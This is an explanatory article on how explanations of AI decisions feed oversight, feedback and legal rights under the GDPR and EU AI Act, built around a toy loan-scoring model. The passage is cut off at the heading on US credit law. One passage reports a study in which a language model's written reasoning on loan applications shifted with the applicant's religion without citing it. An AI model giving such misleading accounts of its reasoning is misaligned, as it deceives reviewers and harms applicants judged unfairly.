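# How explanations of AI decisions lead to action, feedback and changes to the system

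## What are explanations, feedback and oversight loops?

Lenders use machine-learning models to help decide who gets credit, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and online platforms use them to pick out posts for removal. A model takes in facts about a case (its inputs) and returns an output, such as a score, a label or a piece of text. Developers rarely write the calculation by hand and instead fit it to past data. The result can contain millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model produced a particular output. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply those reasons. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the field's basic idea to a 1958 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy, though most of the work is far more recent.

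An explanation is information, for a person or a program, about why a model produced an output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts any evidence, support or reasoning about an output or the process behind it as an explanation, even if it is wrong or nobody can follow it. People usually want something narrower. Miller (2017) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a loan was refused instead of approved, and that they expect one or two causes, not the full list.

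For an explanation to help with the oversight of AI, someone has to be able to act on it, the organisation has to understand that person's reaction correctly, and the reaction has to reach whoever can change the model.

### A loan model

A very small model is enough to show the parts. Suppose a lender scores each application with this formula, with money in thousands:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt − 0.8 × postcode flag − 0.5

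The lender approves applications that score 0 or above. The postcode flag is 1 for applicants who live in districts where earlier borrowers often defaulted, and 0 for everyone else. Applicants also state on the form whether they have lived at their address for less than two years. This fourth input starts with a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect anyone's score yet.

One applicant earns 40, owes 20, lives in a flagged postcode and moved there recently. The score is 1.6 − 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.7, and the lender refuses the loan.

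### The main forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The standard method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In the notation of *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (2018), attributions of this family have the form g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ. Each z is 1 if an input is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a starting value, and every other φ is the contribution of one input. For the refused applicant the starting value is −0.5, and the rest looks like this:

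| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 0.04 | +1.6 |
| Debt | 20 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Postcode flag | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Under two years at the address | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In most models the inputs interact, so the effect of income depends on which other inputs have already been added. SHAP handles this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging the changes for each input. The loan model is a plain sum, so the order makes no difference.

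The reference point matters even here. The contributions in the table compare the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no flag. If the comparison is instead with a typical customer who earns 50, owes 10 and has no flag (score 1.0), the contributions become −0.4 for income, −0.5 for debt and −0.8 for the flag. Income, which was the only factor in the applicant's favour, now counts against them. Either set of contributions, added to the score of its reference person, gives the applicant's score of −0.7.

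A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand a computer's decision about them, contest it, or get a different one next time. In the paper's example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. The definition holds all other variables constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. These explanations are convenient because they don't require anyone to describe the inside of the model.

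One counterfactual for the applicant above is that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been 57.5 instead of 40, which would have raised the score to exactly 0. A debt of 6 instead of 20 also gives a score of 0, and removing the postcode flag gives 0.1. Which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. The debt has to change by less money than the income (14 against 17.5) but by a larger proportion (70% against 44%). Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and suggest that several counterfactuals will often be more useful than one. Not all of them will offer recourse, which is an affected person's ability to obtain a different decision by changing something within their power.

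Rules cover many cases at once. In the loan model, an applicant in a flagged postcode needs an income of at least 32.5 plus 1.25 times the debt, and anyone else needs 12.5 plus 1.25 times the debt. The flag therefore raises the required yearly income by 20,000, which is easy to miss in the table. Schwalbe and Finzel call an explanation of the whole model global and an explanation of a single decision local. Concept explanations are useful where the raw inputs mean little by themselves, as with the pixels of a chest scan. They connect the output to concepts a doctor would use, such as fluid around the lung.

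Language models also produce written reasoning, the text in which they work through a problem before answering. For example, a model acting as a loan officer might write that debt equal to half of an applicant's yearly income is too much. This reasoning reads like a colleague's memo and is easy to follow.

### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

A faithful explanation matches what drove the model's output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses "plausibility" for a separate property, whether the explanation convinces people. Phillips and colleagues stress that faithfulness is also separate from the quality of the decision. For example, the contribution of −0.8 for the postcode is a faithful account of the refusal even if the lender should not use postcodes.

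Written reasoning can have one of the two properties without the other. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on pairs of synthetic loan applications that were meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one application and approved the other. Its reasoning called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the rejection and a concern outweighed by good credit in the approval. A reviewer who read only one of the two responses would have found nothing to object to. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. The shift is small, and some of the rewritten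 applications may also have differed in other ways.

Closer reading does not solve this. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split small language models' reasoning on maths problems into steps and restarted the model 50 times from each step to see how often it still reached its original answer. In one solution, two similar-looking steps each flagged a possible error and went back to check. One did not change the chance of reaching that original answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models did better than a simple baseline at identifying the important steps from the text, but fell well short of the best result the data allowed.

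According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, we should expect such gaps because a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to what produced the answer. They also conclude that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

The problem is older than language models. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that developers fit to imitate the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that such an imitation can match the original's outputs almost perfectly and still use different inputs. Suppose that, in the lender's records, the people in flagged postcodes are exactly the people who moved within the past two years. An imitation that subtracts 0.8 for a recent move and ignores the postcode would reproduce every score. The recent move would be a proxy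 for the flag, meaning an input that carries much of the same information. An applicant who trusted this explanation would wait two years, apply again with the same income and debt, and get the same score of −0.7.

Rudin sees a real case of this in the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may have depended on race only through those correlations. Rudin's remedy is a model designed to be readable, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. One example is a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. The loan formula is readable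 in the same way.

The remedy suits applications like this one, with a few meaningful inputs, where simple models often do as well as complex ones. It helps less with large language models. Rudin also argues that no explanation of an unreadable model can be completely faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. This is a good argument against explanations that imitate the model, but it is weaker against counterfactuals, since anyone with access can run the original model on the changed inputs and see whether the output changes.

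### Feedback and the three layers of oversight

Feedback is any recorded reaction to an output or its explanation that can be used later, such as an applicant's appeal or a reviewer's comment. A reviewer's job is to check or decide cases with the model's help. An override is a reviewer's decision to set aside the model's output, such as the refusal. It settles that one case without changing the formula. An explanation correction addresses the model's reasons, for example by noting that the postcode should not have counted. A reviewer can make one while agreeing with the outcome. A model update is a lasting change to how the system decides, such as a new weight for the flag.

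An oversight loop is a repeated cycle of monitoring a system, intervening and changing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) divides oversight into three layers, each with its own round of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The refused applicant's objection can pass through all three.

Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. The applicant sees the attribution and objects that the postcode has nothing to do with paying back a loan. A loan officer looks at the file, finds a clean record on earlier debts and overrides the refusal. The override doesn't change the model, so a neighbour with identical figures who applies the next day still scores −0.7. The officer therefore also records the reason for the override and sends it to the people who maintain the model.

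In systemic oversight, people review many cases together and can redesign or retrain the system. For example, an analyst notices that officers keep overturning refusals where the postcode flag made the difference, checks the repayment records of borrowers in those districts, and removes the flag from the formula. With the other weights unchanged, the applicant and the neighbour would both score 0.1.

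Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer asks whether the flag was a proxy for ethnicity, and can insist on the change if the analyst hesitates. Monitoring then starts again, because a retrained model could rely on the recent move instead.

Objections don't have to pass through the layers in this order. Gaube and colleagues let any layer alert the others, and they assign roles rather than individuals to the layers, so one person may act in several. In their hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and poor audio combined with a non-native speaker leads to transcription errors and lower scores. The hiring manager checks each candidate's transcription, a technician monitors the scores of whole groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. The example lists no signal from rejected candidates,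 so a way for them to object would have to be added.

The layers can also belong to different organisations. When a lender buys its model, the lender is the deployer and the company that developed the model is the provider, so the lender's analyst may know the right correction but be unable to make it. Gaube and colleagues worked through four cases (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) to see whether their template was usable, but they did not measure whether organisations that adopt it catch more errors.

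### Deciding each case and supervising

If no decision leaves the bank until the loan officer signs it, the officer is part of the decision, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop". If refusals go out automatically and the officer has two days to recall them, the officer supervises, which is usually called "human on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the first officer to a gate and the second to a switch.

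Baum and Laux argue that required approval and a time-limited veto differ in kind, because they lead to different outcomes when the officer does nothing. Older scales of automation placed them on adjacent levels, as if they differed only by degree. If the bank requires approval, inaction means no decision is made, but if it allows a veto, the model's decision stands. The bank then cannot tell from its records whether the officer agreed or never opened the file.

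An officer's signature does not prove that they scrutinized the decision. An officer who signs everything is still a gate that decisions must pass through, but Baum and Laux would not call that person an overseer, because oversight requires preparation and a real ability to intervene. Often the same person has to decide the cases and watch the system, and people who work inside a process tend to lose the distance they need to judge it. If the bank cannot spare a second officer, Baum and Laux would place the independent check at the systemic or compliance layer. There, an analyst who signs no loans can still notice that one officer confirmed 400 refusals in a day and changed none.

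## What can an explanation let someone do, and who may do it?

An analyst who notices that a loan officer confirmed 400 refusals in a day can report it, but can reopen the refusals or change the model only if the job includes that authority. Likewise, anyone else who learns from an explanation what went wrong can fix it only if they have the authority to do so.

The table lists the main actions open to five roles.

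| Role | Action | Explanation needed | What changes | Authority required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Correct data | The inputs used and their values | Their record, and perhaps the decision | Access to their file and a way to have errors fixed |
| Affected person | Contest the decision | The main reasons for it | The decision, if a reviewer agrees | An appeal to someone who can reverse it |
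| Affected person | Change their situation | A counterfactual with changes within their power | Their next application | None, but it takes time and money |
| Reviewer | Accept | The reasons in this case, to compare with the file | The output becomes the decision | Power to decide the case |
| Reviewer | Override | The same, plus facts the model lacked | This one decision | Power to set the output aside |
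| Reviewer | Escalate | A reason that may affect other cases | Who handles the problem | A named person who has to respond |
| Engineer | Fix data | Which records or labels led to the error | The training data, and later the model | Permission to alter the data |
| Engineer | Edit the model | The weight, rule or component responsible | Every later case it affects | Access to the model and approval to release it |
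| Engineer | Retrain | The pattern of errors over many cases | Potentially every later output | The same, plus data and computing power |
| Manager | Restrict use | The kinds of case in which the model fails | Which cases the model handles | Control over how staff use the system |
| Manager | Stop the system | Evidence that the fault is serious or widespread | Whether the system runs at all | Power to switch it off, and another way to decide cases |
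| Auditor | Demand changes | A summary of the whole system and the records behind it | What the organisation has to do | A mandate from law or contract, with consequences for refusal |

In the loan model, the postcode flag took 0.8 off the refused applicant's score. An engineer can respond by removing the flag, and an officer can cite the number to justify an override, but the applicant can do little about it except move house. The applicant would also have been approved with a debt of 6 instead of 20. That counterfactual is more useful to them, but it gives the engineer little idea of what to fix.

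The applicant and the officer are often the first to notice a fault, but their own actions affect the fewest cases. Correcting the fault more widely therefore depends on them reporting it to someone else.

### Matching the explanation to the role

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, similarly divides the evidence according to who needs it. Developers need a detailed account of what happened. Auditors need to know which permissions and which version of the policy applied. An outsider affected by the system may need to know only which action involved them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. A full log could expose sensitive data, but a short summary could leave out what someone needs to challenge the decision. The paper proposes giving each role its own view of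 the same underlying record. At the lender, the applicant's letter and the auditor's file would then carry the same case number.

Experiments in healthcare also suggest that the explanation has to fit the action. *Towards Directive Explanations* (Bhattacharya, 2024) describes two studies in which 100 healthcare experts used a prototype to improve a prediction model by changing its training data. Explanations of the model as a whole did little to help participants choose which data to change. Explanations of the data helped them understand the effects of their changes, and a combination of the two worked best. In a later study, 74 healthcare experts improved the model significantly more when they configured the data by hand than when they used an automated method. These experts could do work listed under engineers in the table because the researchers had given them controls for changing the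 data.

Many useful actions take place outside the AI system. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. From these interviews, the researchers catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people would take with them. Some actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record or messaging a colleague, and others outside it, such as phoning the pharmacist. The catalogue also includes changes of belief. When asked what they would do after learning which variables the model used, one doctor could think only of trusting it more. The participants saw a mock-up with buttons that didn't work, so the catalogue records what they expected to do. It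 doesn't show whether reviewers who see explanations make better decisions.

### Authority on paper and in practice

An organisation can name someone as responsible without giving them any control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a direct test. For each supposedly accountable role, the auditor picks a real action and tests whether the person in that role can see the evidence, reject the action, stop it and reverse it. The auditor also notes the point after which intervening makes no difference. If the control is missing, the organisation either grants it or moves the responsibility to whoever has that control. A lender could ask an officer to override a refusal in a test file and then check whether the refusal letter still goes out.

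The people with the most power to act, and the people most affected, are often absent when organisations examine their systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on AI audits and found that developers played a significant part in 46.6% of them and management in 10.3%. The review counted only those who contributed, so managers may still receive the findings. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that 32% of respondents thought their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. When developers consulted outsiders, they mostly did so to try out a prototype or test the product's ease of use. By then, developers have already made many of the decisions that an affected person might want to question.

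### What an intervention has to specify

Suppose the loan officer writes in the file that the postcode should not have counted. The lender could act on this comment in at least four ways:

- It sets the flag's weight to 0 and leaves the rest of the formula alone, so the applicant gets the loan.
- It deletes the flag and retrains the model. The new model can use the recent move as a proxy, and the applicant then scores −0.7 again.
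- It keeps the formula but requires an officer to look at every refusal in which the flag made the difference. The result then depends on the officer.
- It reverses this one refusal and changes nothing else.

Most explanation methods provide information about a model without defining what anyone may do with it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call interventions based on such explanations ill-posed, a term mathematicians use for problems that lack, for instance, a single solution. According to the paper, researchers need to state exactly what may change, who has the authority to change it, and how the feedback travels through the system. For example, a developer may want to alter the model's parameters or training data, while a doctor may want to impose a safety constraint but have no authority to retrain the model. If nobody has settled these points, an attempted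 fix can break the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user-interface designers have long treated transparency and control as connected goals, partly because explanations without control can frustrate people. They want machine-learning researchers to put this principle into practice by building mechanisms for control, which can be simple. For example, a system could show a doctor several counterfactuals and let the doctor pick the one that reflects how the decision ought to work.

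The argument is convincing for changes to a model, as the four readings of the officer's comment show. It matters less for an applicant who wants a different result next time, because a good counterfactual already specifies what has to change and who has to change it. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactuals as a rare case of a well-defined explanation. A fully specified intervention can also still be a bad one. The lender could decide that the analyst will delete the flag and retrain the model once twenty officers have objected to the flag. This rule specifies what will change, who may change it and how feedback leads to the change, but the applicant may still score −0.7.

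### How often explanations lead nowhere

Moshkovitz and colleagues also claim that explanations rarely influence real work. They surveyed 43 people with experience of explainability and based their main results on the 34 who had used methods that explain a model after training. Of these, 13 people (38.2%) reported difficulty integrating the methods into their workflow or system, and 15 (44.1%) found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Fifteen people, not necessarily the same ones, did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

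These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the 34 respondents were not a random sample and 70.6% of them worked in academia. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The paper at one point describes the 38.2% as people who "could not integrate" explanations, but respondents were asked only about challenges. The 44.1% includes both respondents who struggled to understand the results themselves and those who struggled to explain them to others. The nine people left out of the main results had used only models designed to be readable, and three of them reported trouble with integration and three with end users. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, but their answers suggest that replacing an opaque model would not remove these problems.

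Of the respondents, 44.1% also said the methods had helped significantly, and 32.4% said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute this to informal use, and note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Even if both are true, the result fits poorly with the claim that explanations rarely have any influence.

Their second source of evidence is a survey of 617 explainability papers from two years each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. It classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method, 18% as studying explanations that a user can interact with, and only 11% as reporting a study with real users. But it classified 76% as claiming to show a concrete benefit in experiments, such as finding a bug or improving a model.

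The model recorded what papers claimed, and the researchers checked 25 of its more than 12,000 answers by hand. Its answers matched theirs on 22. An error rate of around 12% barely affects the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it is as large as the share of papers with user studies. The survey also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common, and none of its 20 questions covered whether a paper states who may change what. We therefore learn more from the two surveys about researchers' habits than about what happens to explanations in banks and hospitals.

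### Concreteness and validation

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to judge individual pieces of research on interpretability, the study of how models work, including what happens inside them. It calls research actionable if its insights inform actions with a goal outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or more accurate. It defines an action as a human decision that would not have happened otherwise. This is stricter than the catalogue by Mansi and colleagues. If a doctor trusts the system more after an explanation but still prescribes the same dose, that counts as an action in the catalogue, but probably not under the stricter definition.

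They rate work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. The least concrete work offers only a vague remark that the findings could help safety research, while the most concrete gives full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. An analyst's proposal to set the postcode weight to 0 is very concrete, but it has no validation until someone checks how borrowers in the affected postcodes repay.

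In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which patterns in the text call up stored content. Orgad and colleagues, who include Geva, rate this work low on concreteness because it recommended no specific action, and low on validation because there was no action to test. Later researchers used the idea to develop model editing, in which an engineer changes selected weights to correct a stored fact without retraining the whole model. These methods rate high on both scales because they specify which weights to change and come with experiments on the results.

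The scales have no units, so two people could place the same paper differently. They also leave out who has the authority to act on an explanation. Most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights, so a precise and well-tested method may be useless to a hospital that rents its model from a provider. Orgad and colleagues treat this as a separate barrier and ask researchers to name their audience. Their list runs from developers to policymakers and includes end users who can trust or override an output, but it has no obvious place for a loan applicant, who can do neither.

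Researchers who set out to be useful often fall short by this standard. Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough.

### Is understanding worth having before anyone knows its use?

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim at a complete account of how neural networks work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it was disappointed with its progress and now picks problems where it can measure success. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responds with the story of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. Galileo ground such lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the telescope could reveal distant ships hours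 early. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

One reader objected that Galileo had been struggling with the great questions of astronomy for years, not stargazing idly. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story supports research guided by an important question, which is easier to defend than curiosity about anything at all. It still counts against judging research by its immediate use, because that standard would have put work on ships ahead of the study of moons.

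The essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* defends full understanding on more practical grounds. It compares full understanding to a debugger, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once, whereas a programmer who hunts for a bug by printing out a few values learns a little at a time and can easily be misled. It also argues that people can't tell when a fix will stop working unless they know why it works, and that future models will probably differ a great deal from today's. On both arguments, the benefit of full understanding is better actions later, so the disagreement is largely about how long to wait. A commenter replied that no human can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for partial understanding is already a pragmatist.

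Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau. They consider exploratory work essential and want actionability as a yardstick for the field, without requiring every paper to have an immediate use. Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism at methods that claim to help particular people, and they exempt research into models' internals that is meant as science. They are more critical of the hope that good explanation methods will emerge from trial and error, as happened in deep learning. Deep learning researchers could track their progress by accuracy on shared tests, but explainability has no comparable measure. Google DeepMind's team allows some curiosity-driven work. It explores a topic for about two weeks, then looks for a task on which to test what it has learned, and moves on if it can't find one.

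After these concessions, nobody in the debate defends useless explanations for loan applicants or doctors. The remaining dispute is about which research deserves credit. The 2021 paper on memory is a difficult case for Orgad and colleagues because it rated low on both of their dimensions, yet the editing methods that rate high were built on it. Their standard makes sense for a line of research over several years but is riskier for single papers, which conference reviewers have to judge.

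A more recent result poses the same difficulty. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that the individual neurons of large language models are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. In a preliminary audit of one model, roughly 90% of the units he examined had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers the work important but warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes how engineers who fully understood such models might switch off the parts responsible for deception or watch for it while a model runs. Those uses are still hypothetical, so for now the finding would rate low on validation, as the memory paper did in 2021.

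## What does the law require people to be able to do with an explanation?

The law entitles many refused borrowers to an explanation, but what they can do with it depends on where they live. In the European Union, they can use it to contest a decision that a computer made alone. In the United States, a lender has to give its main reasons but doesn't have to reconsider its decision.

### The GDPR: contesting an automated decision

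Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to these automated decisions can also ask for an explanation, and the organisation must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

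The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, clarified what this phrase means in an Austrian case about a phone contract. A mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in them. The customer, who had a good credit score, wanted to know how the company had reached its result. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not telling her, or at least by not properly justifying why it hadn't. The court enforcing this decision was unsure what information the company had to give her, so it asked the Court of Justice.

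The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used, and how. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the purpose is to let her understand and challenge the decision.

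The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A lender would not meet this requirement if it took its explanation from an imitation model that cited the applicant's recent move instead of their postcode. Sending the applicant the formula would not be enough either, because the Court held that an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A model that an engineer can read, as Rudin recommends, therefore makes it easier for the lender to comply, but the lender still has to explain the decision in terms the applicant can understand.

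The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not make this compulsory, and a counterfactual may not be enough by itself. In the loan example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of 57.5, but the applicant would not learn from this that the lender had also used their postcode.

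Companies often object that an explanation would give away trade secrets. The Court held that a company raising this objection must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National legislation may not automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved.

In the Austrian case, the operator had refused the contract, but the scoring company had to provide the explanation. This split is common in credit, and it could have left customers with nobody to ask. The operator could have said that it didn't know how the score was produced, and the scoring company could have said that it hadn't decided anything. The Court had already addressed the scoring company's possible reply in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose clients rely heavily on its scores.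 As Baum and Laux note, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

Neither Article 15 nor Article 22 of the GDPR obliges an organisation to change its model after a successful challenge. The right to contest works much like the appeals that the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer, in that someone reviews a single decision. Reversing that decision doesn't change the model. Data protection authorities, however, can order an organisation to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, or ban the processing altogether. A complaint can therefore lead to a change in the model, but only if the authority finds that the processing is unlawful, not merely that the model is unwise.

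### The AI Act: overseeing the system

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another extension if the standards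 are late again.

Four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Date for a credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can interpret, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent people, monitor the system and report risks | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release | 2 August 2026 on paper |
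| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person it affects | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to listing what a reviewer must be able to do. The full wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly with the tools available. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely. Providers have to make them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

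The article does not require the reviewer to record why they overrode an output, or anyone else to respond. It also doesn't guarantee an explanation of each output. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A provider can therefore sell a system that lacks this ability, as long as deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately.

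Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a human on the loop, who oversees the system, whereas lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision. If Baum and Laux are right, a lender could escape Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal, because the decision would no longer be fully automated, and still have nobody who exercises the oversight that Article 14 requires.

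Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer whose override doesn't stop the refusal letter lacks that authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to believe that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial legislation already imposes on them.

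Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. Article 9 requires the provider to use this analysis when reviewing the system's risks, and to remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible. If the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

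In the loan example, the officer's objection to the postcode flag could go through all of these steps. The lender notices a pattern of overrides and tells the company that built the model. If that company finds that the flag disadvantages an ethnic minority, it has to correct the system. Neither the GDPR's right to an explanation nor US credit law includes an equivalent duty.

However, only a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or a breach of the Act, triggers this route, so twenty officers who think the flag predicts repayment poorly may not trigger it. Article 9 is also slightly loosely worded. Providers must evaluate risks that monitoring reveals, but the next step requires measures only against risks they identified in their original analysis. The article calls the process continuous and iterative, so a newly discovered risk should enter that analysis in the next round, but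 it sets no deadline for that round.

Providers will not know for some time what the authorities expect of their monitoring. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory template and instead required the European Commission to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for credit models.

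### Does Article 86 already apply?

Article 86 gives affected people the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Steptoe describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising other rights. Austria's ministry for social affairs, the Sozialministerium (2025), says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

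The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so it still applies when a loan officer is involved. This is its main advantage over the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in a commentary that it may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice. That is plausible for fully automated refusals, which the GDPR already covers, but less so for refusals that an officer signs. The right is less useful in medicine because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Patients can't invoke it if the AI tool that processed their scan counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

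The amended Article 113 of the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date, with exceptions. These include the postponement of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions. On paper, then, both this right and the monitoring duty in Article 72 have applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the high-risk duties apply to credit models.

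It is doubtful whether a borrower could enforce Article 86 today. It refers to high-risk systems in Annex III, but the Omnibus postponed Article 6, the rule that makes those systems high-risk. A borrower could argue that the reference is clear enough without Article 6, because the annex itself names creditworthiness.

Article 111(2) is harder to overcome. It says that "this Regulation" covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Those systems include every credit model in use in December 2026. Read literally, the provision exempts the lender from Article 86 and everything else in the Act except the outright bans. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The text is not limited to design requirements, though one could argue that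 the legislators meant to exempt old systems only from those, since the Omnibus describes the provision as a grace period and explains it in terms of selling further units. Until a court decides, a refused borrower has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

The Act also lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A complaint could lead to a change in the model, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had not yet appointed an authority to receive one, and that only a few, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of a contact point.

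### US credit law: specific reasons

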